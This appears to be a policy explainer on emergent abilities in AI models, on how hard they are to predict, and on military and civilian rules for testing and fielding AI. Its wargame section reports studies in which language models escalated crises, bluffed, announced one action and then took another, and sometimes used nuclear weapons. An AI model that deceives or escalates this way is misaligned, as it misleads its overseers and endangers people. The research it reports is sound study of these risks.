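| Ganguli and colleagues | An abrupt gain on one task as models grow | Daily weather and seasonal averages | Came 14 months later | Companies will keep building models whose harms they can't foresee, so test more widely |
| CSET | Two meanings, kept apart | Ant colonies; three-digit addition | Explained, with its limits | Prediction is improving but has serious gaps |
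| Center for AI Policy | A sudden new ability after a small, gradual change | Boiling water, flashover, carpenter ants | Not mentioned | Assume that future systems will have new abilities, some of them dangerous |
| Bengio and colleagues | A sudden jump; in the glossary, an unexpected ability that arises during training | Adding large numbers step by step | Cited as part of a disagreement | Planning is hard because nobody can say when important abilities will arrive |

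### Different meanings of one word

Only CSET clearly separates the older meaning of emergence from the one that AI researchers adopted around 2022. It illustrates the older meaning with ant colonies, market prices and bureaucracies, whose behaviour is hard to work out from their individual parts. A car is different, because its designers can explain it part by part. Language models are more like ant colonies, because nobody programs into them the fact that apples grow on trees. CSET describes such abilities as "discovered, not designed", and in this older sense even the abilities that everyone expected are emergent.

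CSET then turns to abilities that appear suddenly and unpredictably as models grow, and uses a basketball player to show how loose Wei and colleagues' definition is. A professional can do things they couldn't do at age five, but only because of many small improvements, and Wei and colleagues did not mean to include abilities that develop this way. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a research agenda, also calls for a tighter definition, because the current one seems to make an abrupt improvement necessary for emergence but not sufficient.

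The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines emergent capabilities in its glossary as ones that arise unexpectedly "during training", but the example in its main text arose after training, when prompting models to work step by step sharply improved their ability to add large numbers. An official who relied on the glossary might assume that a finished model can't gain new capabilities, though new prompts and tools can still add to what it does. The glossary also calls emergent capabilities hard to predict "even with full information about the training setup". That is true of many capabilities but not all, since OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's programming scores very accurately from much smaller models.

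The Center for AI Policy attributes emergence to increases in parameters, data and computation, but its examples have different causes. Step-by-step reasoning depends on the prompt. Grokking happens while a single network trains, as did the change in AlphaZero, a chess program that rapidly began to value its king's safety after 32,000 training steps. All of these are real changes in what a system does, but the list gives little help to a reader who wants to know when to test for them.

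### Analogies and what they leave out

Ganguli and colleagues compare a model's overall performance to a seasonal average and its performance on a single task to the weather on a single day. The average is easier to predict because it varies much less than individual days do. Forecasts of weather and of abilities are also both better at short range, a similarity they do not mention. The comparison does not hold over time, because a hot day passes but a model that has learned to write exploits can keep writing them.

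The Center for AI Policy's comparison with boiling water is more misleading. It conveys suddenness well, but water boils at a predictable temperature, whereas policymakers worry about abilities that arrive without warning. Flashover, when a whole room bursts into flames at once, is a closer comparison because firefighters know the danger signs but not the exact moment. The carpenter ants, which are harmless in small numbers but can destroy a house as a colony, illustrate emergence in the older sense, which does not require sudden change.

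All three comparisons are meant to show that a "relatively small and gradual change" can have a large effect. But GPT-3's jump in ability to add numbers followed a 14-fold increase in training compute. The Center for AI Policy also contrasts GPT-1, which could answer extremely basic questions in 2018, with GPT-4, which could translate Chinese and debug code. The contrast is good evidence of fast progress over several years, but it does not show that any single ability arrived suddenly.

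The most useful example for an official is an experiment by Ganguli and colleagues that shows no clear jump in ability. They asked language models to predict, from a short description, whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. The researchers chose this task because they think machines should not make such predictions. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a risk score already used for defendants there. When the description included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

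Ganguli and colleagues call this abrupt emergence, but they also report that accuracy increased with model size and that the racial disparity rose smoothly from about 12 billion parameters. The ability could have gone unnoticed simply because people did not normally use or test language models for this task. A regulator who watched only for sudden jumps would miss such abilities.

They also give the example of AI Dungeon, a video game whose makers fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players found that with the right prompts they could get it to discuss any subject, because the model kept its full range of abilities even though the product had a narrow purpose.

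### Partial credit, and why it may not help in time

CSET's explainer uses partial credit, which most readers know from school, to explain the mirage argument. It makes a small error by applying the argument to three-digit addition, which Schaeffer and colleagues did not test, and where partial credit would make the jump less abrupt but not remove it. The error matters little to a general reader because the principle is right.

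CSET cautions that the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters in practice, and that Schaeffer and colleagues devised their smoother scores only after other researchers had found the jumps. It considers whether such scores would work before a jump has been found to be a significant unresolved question.

CSET uses an experiment by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, to show why some capabilities may be hard to forecast. Groups of researchers, some with a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks. The models of the time did not seem to help. To forecast when a later model would help, someone would first have to divide the planning into parts, find a score for each part that improves smoothly, and know how the parts combine. For addition problems, the parts are digits, but nobody has a comparable list for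 planning an attack, and CSET says only that scores of this kind could "perhaps" exist.

The trials also took place almost a year after GPT-4's release, so a forecaster who relied on such experiments would have very few results from which to project a trend. The finding soon went out of date. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

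CSET ends with five takeaways:

1. Language models sometimes have abilities that their developers did not predict, because developers test for abilities only after training. This is neither magical nor inexplicable.
2. Scaling laws and smoother scores have improved prediction.
3. Serious gaps remain. New training methods, data and prompts keep changing what models can do, smooth scores may be hard to devise, and nobody can predict an ability that they didn't think to measure.
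4. Sudden and unpredictable advances, especially in dangerous abilities, may leave no time to put safeguards in place.
5. Researchers need to do much more work on predicting and measuring abilities, including their effects in the real world.

These points have held up well. The first is slightly too simple, because developers also test models during training. Later forecasting research supports the third, but such research still depends on a named task and a way to mark the answers. The fourth is incomplete, because a gradual improvement that nobody measures leaves no more time for safeguards than a sudden one, as the experiment on reoffending suggests.

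### The 2024 hypothetical and what followed

To illustrate the danger of sudden advances, CSET imagined that models "suddenly became able to identify and exploit critical software vulnerabilities" once they reached a certain scale. Two years later, Claude Mythos Preview could do both.

AI systems, however, became good at finding software flaws before they became good at exploiting them. According to Bengio and colleagues, by the end of 2025 an AI agent in one competition had identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and Google's Big Sleep agent had reportedly helped foil an attempt to exploit a flaw. The sharp rise in spring 2026 was mainly in writing exploits, and there is no public evidence that it came from models passing a certain size.

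CSET's main fear was that defenders would have no time to respond, but they got some because Anthropic chose to restrict access to the model. Officials need to know that the amount of warning depends on who discovers the ability first and what they decide to do about it, and the hypothetical leaves this out.

### "Teaching themselves skills"

On 16 April 2023, the US television programme *60 Minutes* reported that "some AI systems are teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have." In the transcript, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* (2023), the correspondent, Scott Pelley, gives one example, a Google program that adapted "on its own" after someone prompted it in Bengali, a language "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a Google vice-president, then says that after very little prompting the program could translate "all of Bengali".

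The program was PaLM, and its training data included Bengali. BuzzFeed News reported that the researcher Margaret Mitchell found in Google's own paper that Bengali made up 0.026% of the data. That is a small share of a very large amount. In a dataset of 300 billion tokens, the size of GPT-3's, it would come to 78 million tokens.

The claim that PaLM was not trained to know Bengali seems to have started as something narrower and more accurate. When Google presented the model in 2022, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that PaLM had never seen matching sentences in Bengali and English, and that nobody had explicitly taught it to translate or to answer questions. On television, this became the broader claim that it had not been trained to know Bengali at all. Quartz then reported that Manyika had discussed how the system "taught itself Bengali", although in the transcript he mentions only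 prompting and translation. After the broadcast, a Google spokesperson repeated that the company had trained PaLM to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but not to translate between them.

The evidence supported the interesting but less mysterious conclusion that a model that has learned two languages from separate texts can translate between them without specific training in translation. It can't produce a language it has never seen. The linguist Emily Bender also objected that "all of Bengali" was an unsubstantiated claim, because Manyika did not say how anyone had tested it. The example is not evidence that ability jumps suddenly with scale, since nobody in the programme compared PaLM with smaller models.

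"Teaching itself" is a fair description of some systems, such as AlphaZero, which featured in the same programme and learned chess by playing tens of millions of games against itself. A language model does nothing comparable in its initial training, when people choose the text and a procedure they designed adjusts the parameters. Bender told BuzzFeed News that talk of mysterious emergent properties makes it harder to write appropriate regulation and lets companies shift responsibility onto their systems. This is the most serious problem with the phrase, because it suggests that nobody could have done anything about the outcome, although Google had chosen both the training data and the tests.

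### "Debunked by rigorous statistical analysis"

The Science Committee of the US House of Representatives distorted the research in the opposite direction. According to CSET, the committee wrote that, as a result of the mirage paper, the original paper on emergent abilities had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis".

Schaeffer and colleagues had made a more limited claim in their abstract, that emergent abilities "may not be a fundamental property of scaling AI models". Their evidence showed that scoring rules can create jumps, not that every reported jump was an illusion, and later researchers found thresholds that remained under finer scoring. The original definition of emergence also still held, because under exact scoring the larger models could do sums that the smaller ones nearly always got wrong.

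The researchers' own university had already overstated their findings. A 2023 news article from Stanford HAI, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, told readers that they need not worry about "accidentally stumbling onto" artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. It quoted Schaeffer as saying of such a system that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The researchers' paper did not test this. The article also reported that 25 of 29 scoring rules revealed "continuous, linear growth" in ability, but the survey had only looked for jumps, and finding none does not show that growth was linear.

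The committee may never have seen this article, but both mistook evidence about whether improvement is sudden for evidence about whether anyone can predict it. A smooth curve is reassuring only if somebody is measuring the right thing before the ability matters. "Teaching themselves" causes needless alarm and blurs responsibility, but "debunked" is probably the more dangerous distortion for an official because it suggests that there will be a warning when there may be none.

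The Center for AI Policy's overview did not mention the mirage argument, which was already 11 months old. A reader who had learned that emergence means a sudden change, and then heard that sudden changes were an illusion, might reasonably have dismissed the overview's advice too. But that advice does not depend on suddenness, since models that improve steadily will also gain dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues at least tell their readers that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are. They cite the mirage paper without explaining partial credit, so an official learns that there is a dispute but not what it is about.

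### What has aged

The older accounts put too much weight on the size of models. Ganguli and colleagues warned that harmful abilities absent from small models might appear in large ones, and the Center for AI Policy attributed much of AI's progress to "simply feeding more computational resources" to systems. CSET also defined the newer sense of emergence by scale, although it warned that a simple prompt discovered after training can greatly improve a model's performance. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that improvements increasingly came from post-training and from extra computation while a model answers. Larger training runs still help, but an official who watches only for the next giant model will overlook new abilities in existing models.

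Rising costs have weakened the case for Ganguli and colleagues' proposal that governments give universities enough computing power to study the largest models. They argued that this was affordable because training a model like GPT-3 cost between $1 million and $10 million, while the Large Hadron Collider cost $5 billion to build. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million and expect the next generation to need between $1 billion and $10 billion, so a single run could cost as much as the collider. Ganguli and colleagues' proposal for tools that search for unknown abilities, in addition to fixed tests of known ones, has held up much better.

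Their account of incentives still holds. Because scaling laws let a company estimate what an overall improvement will cost, investing in a larger model is less risky than most research. The harms are harder to estimate, so companies have good reason to build systems before anyone understands the consequences. They thought abrupt jumps in capability affected "only a minority of tasks" but were not especially rare. This was an impression from experience, and they asked for a systematic study.

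Even the newest account, by Bengio and colleagues, was soon out of date on what AI systems can do. Using evidence published before December 2025, they wrote that the best systems had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person just over two hours. By November 2026, METR's estimate of that task length was about a working week, on a revised set of tasks. Bengio and colleagues also wrote that most experts agreed AI could not do multi-day projects or mathematics that requires new insight, yet models had solved open mathematical problems by the summer of 2026. They acknowledge that such reviews are snapshots. Policymakers should therefore cite the report for how abilities arise and how tests can fail, and use newer sources for current limits.

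### A statement an official could rely on

Developers learn what an AI model can do by testing it after training, so a new model may have abilities that nobody designed or expected. Overall progress is fairly predictable, but it is much harder to predict when a particular ability will appear, especially if nobody has thought to test for it. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly because a test gives no credit for partial success. Other jumps remain when the scoring is finer, and steady improvement can also surprise people. Better prompts, tools and further training can add abilities to a finished model. If a test finds no dangerous ability, the result applies only to the model as the testers set it up, and they should repeat the test when the set-up or the available methods change.

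## Military decisions when a system's behaviour cannot be fully foreseen

Armed forces need more foresight than most users of AI, because the law requires a commander to judge an attack before it happens. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) forbids attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts this rule. Commanders must also aim only at military targets and take precautions to spare civilians, and they cannot meet any of these duties without a reasonable idea of what the weapon will do.

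The word "expected" means the commander need not be certain. An artillery officer doesn't know exactly where the next shell will land, but test firings show how widely shells scatter, and the officer can aim so that no hospital lies within that area. Similarly, a commander using an AI system needs a trustworthy estimate of how often and how badly it goes wrong where it will be used, not an explanation of every calculation inside it. Shells follow the same physics on the battlefield as on the test range, but image-recognition software that works well in one region may fail in another.

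The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares several terms that governments use for the human role. British policy refers to "context-appropriate human involvement" and NATO's to "clear human responsibility", while 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025. None of these phrases specifies an acceptable error rate or a minimum time for a person to decide.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

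The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and go through realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, "including analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior".

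The directive does not define that last phrase. It probably uses "emergent" in the older sense, for behaviour that arises when the parts of a system interact. Taken literally, the requirement is impossible to meet, because nobody can analyse behaviour they have neither anticipated nor seen. In practice, testers can vary the conditions widely and investigate anything odd, but they cannot be sure they have found all such behaviour.

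The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model like Claude Mythos Preview if the military used it to attack an enemy's networks. The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapons, so it is unclear whether it covers software that only recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for updating the definition of a weapon system to include the whole chain from finding a target to striking it.

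Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are several kinds of operator-supervised defence, such as systems that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. The deputy secretary can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a department spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department still says little about which weapons are reviewed, so outsiders can't tell how strict the process is.

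On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton (2026) still described the 2023 reviews as current in *Winning by the Rules*. The 2023 text therefore remains the best public guide to the process, although a newer version may differ.

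NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a bill in Congress that would write some of the directive's testing requirements into law and make the department report incidents. A Senate committee approved detailed rules in the summer, but Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that the House version left more to the Pentagon and that it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law.

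### From the test range to the software update

Consider an invented drone that circles over an area, recognises armoured vehicles with a camera and a neural network, and attacks them without asking an operator. It would need senior review, and the directive would apply to it at five stages:

| Stage | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Before development | Three senior officials check the design, the testing plans and a preliminary legal review |
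| Testing | Realistic trials, including enemy countermeasures and a search for emergent behaviour |
| Before fielding | Three senior officials check the test results, operator training, monitoring and a full legal review |
| In use | The armed service watches for changes in the surroundings or the system that call for more tests |
| After an update | Testers check that safety features still work; a substantially different algorithm needs both senior reviews again |

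Unexpected behaviour can originate when developers choose the training images and list the situations a drone will face. If nobody thinks of a farm vehicle with a long metal boom, it will probably be missing from both the training data and the tests.

Trials reduce uncertainty only slowly. If a drone makes no mistakes in 300 trials, the testers can be fairly confident that its error rate is below 1%, but that still allows for several wrong attacks in a thousand. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake, and the result applies only to conditions like those in the trials.

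Conditions change once the drone is in use, partly because the enemy changes them. The directive requires a weapon to break off or ask an operator if it can't complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. This limits the damage from a drone that wanders, but it won't stop one that stays in the right area and mistakes a bus for a tank. Before approving a weapon for use, officials must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered in the field.

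An update can fix one problem and create another. Suppose the first version of the drone's software misidentifies 4% of all vehicles. Engineers retrain it on images from the war zone, and the error rate falls to 2%. But buses, which make up 5% of the traffic, are rare in the new images, and the error rate for them rises from 4% to 10%. The drone is now more dangerous to civilians despite its lower overall error rate, and testers would notice only if they scored buses separately.

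It is also unclear when an updated algorithm is "substantially" different. Retraining can change every parameter in a network while leaving the surrounding program unchanged. Wood and Hamilton note that small changes to the data can shift a large model's behaviour in ways that are hard to detect, and that testing can take longer than building the next version. If the drone's software changes every two weeks, repeating the 300 trials each time would take 7,800 trials a year. The directive encourages simulation, which is much cheaper but covers only the conditions its designers included.

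Wood and Hamilton want review to run alongside development instead of starting at the end. They propose that the military place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies. The companies would be free to use the advice or not. This should catch some problems before engineers build more versions on top of them. It would not reduce the number of trials needed to measure a low error rate, and a company in a hurry could ignore the advisers.

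### The missing tools for predicting accuracy

A commander needs to know how a system will perform in the next war, which may be very different from the conditions it was tested in. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, a report for the think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon lacks the tools to predict this. Some individual programmes have excellent measures, but Kuntz found no sign of shared ones to inform decisions in the field, in the command centre and in the White House Situation Room. A commander cannot use the department's general principles, such as that AI should be "reliable" and "governable", to predict how many of a system's targets will be wrong.

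Kuntz is most concerned about sensor and firing networks. Such a network would identify enemy targets across a theatre of war, assign a weapon to each and launch it, on a person's order or automatically under preset conditions. She found no public evidence that a network of this size exists. Israel's Iron Dome does a similar job on a much smaller scale and reportedly stops 90% of the missiles fired at the areas it covers, but enough missiles at once would overwhelm it.

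Invented numbers show why an accuracy figure from one place can mislead in another. Suppose image-recognition software correctly labels 95% of tanks and wrongly labels 1% of other vehicles as tanks:

| Setting | Tanks | Other vehicles | Tanks correctly labelled | Other vehicles labelled as tanks | Labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured column in open country | 900 | 100 | 855 | 1 | 99.9% |
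| Suburb with a few tanks | 100 | 9,900 | 95 | 99 | 49% |

The software has the same error rates in both settings, yet in the suburb, more than half of the vehicles it labels as tanks are not tanks. A real change of setting would be worse, because the 95% and the 1% would change too. To predict accuracy, the military needs to know the software's error rate for each kind of object, how common each kind will be, and how the new conditions will affect the errors. Testers can measure error rates on a range, but the other two depend on the war.

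To build better analytical tools, Kuntz recommends giving a few senior commanders their own budgets for AI and drones for two to four years, with tests in carefully measured wargames. The commanders and the Pentagon's AI office would each develop a set of tools, and the defence secretary would later adopt the better one. This competition makes sense when nobody knows which method will work. However, it would not produce data from a real war, and the commanders would be judging tools that determine whether they can use their own new weapons.

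### Swarms, advice and general-purpose models

The right test for a military AI system depends on the kind of system. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that a criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another, and that debates should name the system and its use. For example, the worry that an officer will trust a computer's advice too readily applies to software that recommends targets, but not to a drone that has lost contact with its operator.

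#### Drone swarms

In a swarm, each drone reacts to its neighbours, so the group can do things that no one programmed into any single drone. In an essay for the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, the researcher Daniel Trusilo argues that this can make each drone less predictable and the swarm more reliable. Drones that change course to fill gaps are harder to track individually, but they are harder to defend against and more likely to complete the mission.

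A group of drones can be reliable even if each drone is not. If each of ten drones has an independent 50% chance of getting past the defences, at least one gets through 99.9% of the time. But drones that run the same software can all fail at once. If one jamming signal stops either all of them or none, the chance that at least one gets through falls to 50%, the same as for a single drone.

Trusilo concludes that critics and supporters of drone swarms can both be right, depending on whether they assess the individual drone or the whole swarm. That conclusion is reasonable for an unarmed swarm mapping a coastline, because it doesn't matter which drone photographs which bay. If the drones are armed, the commander has to consider what each strike might hit. A swarm that reliably destroys an air-defence battery may still be unlawful to use if nobody can predict where its other munitions will fall.

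Testers can also learn little about a large swarm from a small trial. Five drones form 10 pairs that can affect each other, while 50 form 1,225, and some group behaviour may appear only when many drones crowd into the same space. Testers need to fly or simulate swarms of the size that will be deployed. Commanders can also limit the harm by restricting a mission's area and duration, even when they can't predict each drone's path.

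#### Decision-support systems

A decision-support system informs or recommends a decision that a person then takes. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a 2025 CSET brief by Probasco, Toner and colleagues, focuses on three things a commander should consider: the system's scope, its data and the role of human judgement.

A system that is good at one question may be poor at a similar one. When software counts ships in a harbour from satellite images, someone can check the count. If an officer asks the same software whether the fleet is about to attack, the answer depends on the intentions of a few people, and there have been too few comparable crises to learn from. Training data from years of peacetime movements also contains few examples of the war preparations the system is supposed to detect, and an enemy who knows this can make those preparations look routine.

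Human judgement is the usual safeguard, but it takes time and independent information. If a system recommends 300 targets a day and one officer reviews them all in an eight-hour shift, each gets 96 seconds. An officer who sees only the system's summary has little basis for rejecting its recommendations. Wood, Robbins and colleagues raise other concerns, including automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily) and a bias towards taking action. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

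The rules address autonomous weapons more fully than the danger that officers will approve a system's recommendations without properly checking them. A weapon that attacks only targets a person has approved counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, even if that person approves nearly every recommendation within seconds. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is not always clear. A useful check would be to insert known errors among the recommendations and measure how many the officers catch, because their approval adds little protection if they catch few.

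#### General-purpose language models

Language models are the hardest of these systems to certify, because nobody can list everything they will be used for. The directive requires the military's AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within them. But the same general-purpose model can summarise reports and help plan an air strike, and testing it on the first task gives little evidence of how it will perform on the second.

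Each new model version or harness also makes earlier tests less relevant. Yet the White House wants the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay". Its memorandum gave agencies 120 days both to speed up purchasing and to submit standard testing methods, so the purchasing rules could change before anyone had tried the methods.

The memorandum also bars companies from materially changing an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This should help testers, because a unit could keep the version it has tested. But the unit's model would grow older while its rivals may be using newer ones, and people could still change the prompts and tools around it.

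The military also relies less on suppliers' limits than it did. According to the Arms Control Association, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy in January 2026 requiring suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models, and the department then had a dispute with Anthropic. If a supplier knows its model is unreliable at a task, this policy may leave the military's own testers as the main check on using it for that task.

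### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have used wargames to study how language models tend to act when they are in charge. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had copies of a single model lead eight imaginary countries in each game. On each of 14 simulated days, each copy chose from 27 actions, which ranged from negotiation and trade to invasion and nuclear attack. The games began in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, and ran ten games for each combination of model and starting situation.

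All five models escalated, often in ways that were hard to predict, and arms races developed even in the scenario that began peacefully. In rare cases, a model used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm was the most erratic. These models are now obsolete, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. But the comparison suggests that post-training can strongly affect how a model behaves in a crisis, so a buyer can't assume that two versions of a model will behave alike.

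In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set newer models against each other in pairs. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game also included accidents that made an action more severe than the model had chosen.

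In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefields rather than cities. All-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or made a lasting concession, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-threats more often than to compliance. The models also bluffed, and they reasoned at length about what the other side believed.

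The effect of deadlines is perhaps the most useful finding for testers. In games without a fixed end, GPT-5.2 was restrained and usually lost. When it knew the game would end on a certain turn, it escalated sharply and won most of its games. Someone who had tested it only without a deadline would have called it cautious. Real crises often involve deadlines, but testers could easily leave them out of their tests because they would have no reason to suspect that a time limit matters so much.

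These games can show that a model's behaviour depends on its version, instructions and situation, and they can reveal a dangerous tendency nobody had thought to look for, but they can't show how likely a real war is. The models had no advisers or allies to restrain them, and nobody died if they chose badly. They may have treated the crisis as fiction, and the strategy books and thrillers in their training data may have shaped how they played. A menu that lists many kinds of attack may also encourage attacks. The 95% figure would be more informative if human players had faced the same opponents and rules.

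No government is known to have given a language model authority over nuclear weapons. A more realistic danger is that a leader in a hurry asks one for advice. To study that, researchers would need to test whether human teams escalate more when advised by a model that tends to recommend escalation than when they have a cautious model or none.

### The case for fielding early and the case for waiting

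Supporters of early fielding base their case on geography. Kuntz points out that the United States can no longer count on having months to move its forces into place, as it did before the Gulf War of 1991, because China and others can now strike ports, airfields and ships along the way. The sea between China and Taiwan is about 100 miles wide. Once an invasion fleet set out, there might be no time to send heavy forces, and a network that quickly assigned missiles to ships might be the only way to stop it. Such a network might also deter the invasion. On this view, waiting for perfect predictability would lead to deaths, because a military without the imperfect system may be defeated.

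They also argue that armed forces can learn some things only through use. Wood and Hamilton note that militaries in Ukraine have adapted equipment and software within days, and testers in a laboratory can't think of every countermeasure an enemy will try. People also make terrible mistakes in war, so an AI system should be compared with the soldiers or older weapons it would replace. If it hits fewer civilians than they do, delaying it means more civilians will die.

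The US government is acting on this view. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. It will bring the armed services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters.

The case for waiting rests on the consequences of a fielded system's errors. A tired soldier makes one mistake at a time, but a thousand drones running the same flawed software can all make the same mistake on the same day. In a letter to the defense secretary about the planned update to the directive, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warns that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on US or allied troops and on civilians in countries that host US bases. Those countries might then close the bases or their airspace. An enemy who understood this could trick a hastily fielded weapon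 into causing such an incident.

That argument reverses the case from geography, because the United States can't fight across an ocean without its allies' bases. Learning from use also has limits. A patrol drone that flies every day produces plenty of data, but a network built to stop an invasion may be used in combat only once, and its peacetime record would be a poor guide to its performance under jamming and mass attack. Better testing would not satisfy some critics. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a growing number of states and organisations want regulation or a ban on ethical grounds.

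The two sides disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. Early use makes most sense where mistakes are small, visible and easy to correct, as with supply planning, unarmed reconnaissance or translation. It is also easier to justify for a system that shoots down missiles over a limited area, because a missile may land before a person can respond. It makes least sense for a theatre-wide network that can start an attack automatically, because one error could start or widen a war and no one could undo it.

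For everything in between, the argument for learning through use holds only if someone records the failures. A unit may report no incidents because its weapon is excellent or because its reporting system is poor. The Senate bill's incident reports would therefore help both supporters and critics of fast fielding.

### Not knowing what a rival's AI can do

Armed forces know even less about a rival's AI than about their own. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a rival has, but not what its AI models can do. Parades and published benchmark scores reveal little about how a system would perform in war, and a rival has reasons to exaggerate some abilities and hide others. After the cryptography findings of December 2026, for example, governments may wonder whether a rival can read their messages.

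This uncertainty can give a government a reason to rush even if it thinks its rival's system will probably fail. Suppose that fielding a poorly tested system would cause 3 units of damage from accidents, while waiting another year would cause 10 units if the rival's system works and none if it doesn't. Fielding now would then cause less damage on average whenever the rival's system has more than a 30% chance of working.

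The rival can make the same calculation. Each side may take the other's haste as evidence that its system works, which raises both estimates and makes waiting look even worse. The result depends heavily on how much harm an accident would do. If that harm were 8 units instead of 3, rushing would make sense only at estimates above 80%. Governments that overlook or underestimate accidents will therefore rush more often than they should, even by their own standards.

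Uncertainty also makes it harder to interpret a rival's actions. If an autonomous drone crosses a border and fires, the other side has to decide whether someone ordered the attack, the software failed or a third party interfered. A government may treat a malfunction as an act of war if it believes the drones are reliable, or dismiss the start of a real attack if it believes they often fail. Faster systems leave less time to find out what happened, and according to Kuntz, some analysts therefore fear that speed will cause unwanted escalation. A government can also misjudge its own system. If it expects its network to stop an invasion and the network fails, it may discover too late that it should have made concessions or kept more troops in the area.

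Direct contact between governments can reduce some of these risks without revealing how any system works. Axios reported that, after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Such a channel could help with the drone at the border if each side believes what the other tells it.

In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while according to China's account, AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

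Even a written promise would leave open what counts as human control. A person who approves each target is in control, but on a looser reading, so is a person who switches a weapon to automatic and lets it choose targets for a week. The US directive allows autonomous weapons as long as commanders can exercise "appropriate" judgement, so the United States could accept China's phrase without changing any of its weapons. Neither country could easily check the other's compliance, because a software change can switch the same drone between running with and without human approval.

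On 21 November, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draw up a text. The governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

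The Autonomous Warfare Command will probably have been operating for about a year when the experts finish. Many of the systems they discuss will probably have been updated several times by then, so a list of forbidden technologies could already be out of date. Rules about what a commander must be able to do would last longer. They could require a commander to limit where, for how long and against what a weapon may act, to call off an attack, and to withdraw the weapon when its software or surroundings have changed beyond what testers examined.

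## Civilian decisions about rules, testing and release

Any rule about AI needs a trigger, a fact that determines when a developer or official should act. Civilian rules use the amount of computation in training, the results of tests for dangerous abilities, a planned release, or an accident. Some of these triggers work even if nobody has thought of a particular ability, while others work only after somebody has found it.

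### Training compute as a trigger

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test and secure the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers above that threshold must publish a report when they release a model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so the European threshold is roughly 30 times that amount and the Californian one roughly 300 times.

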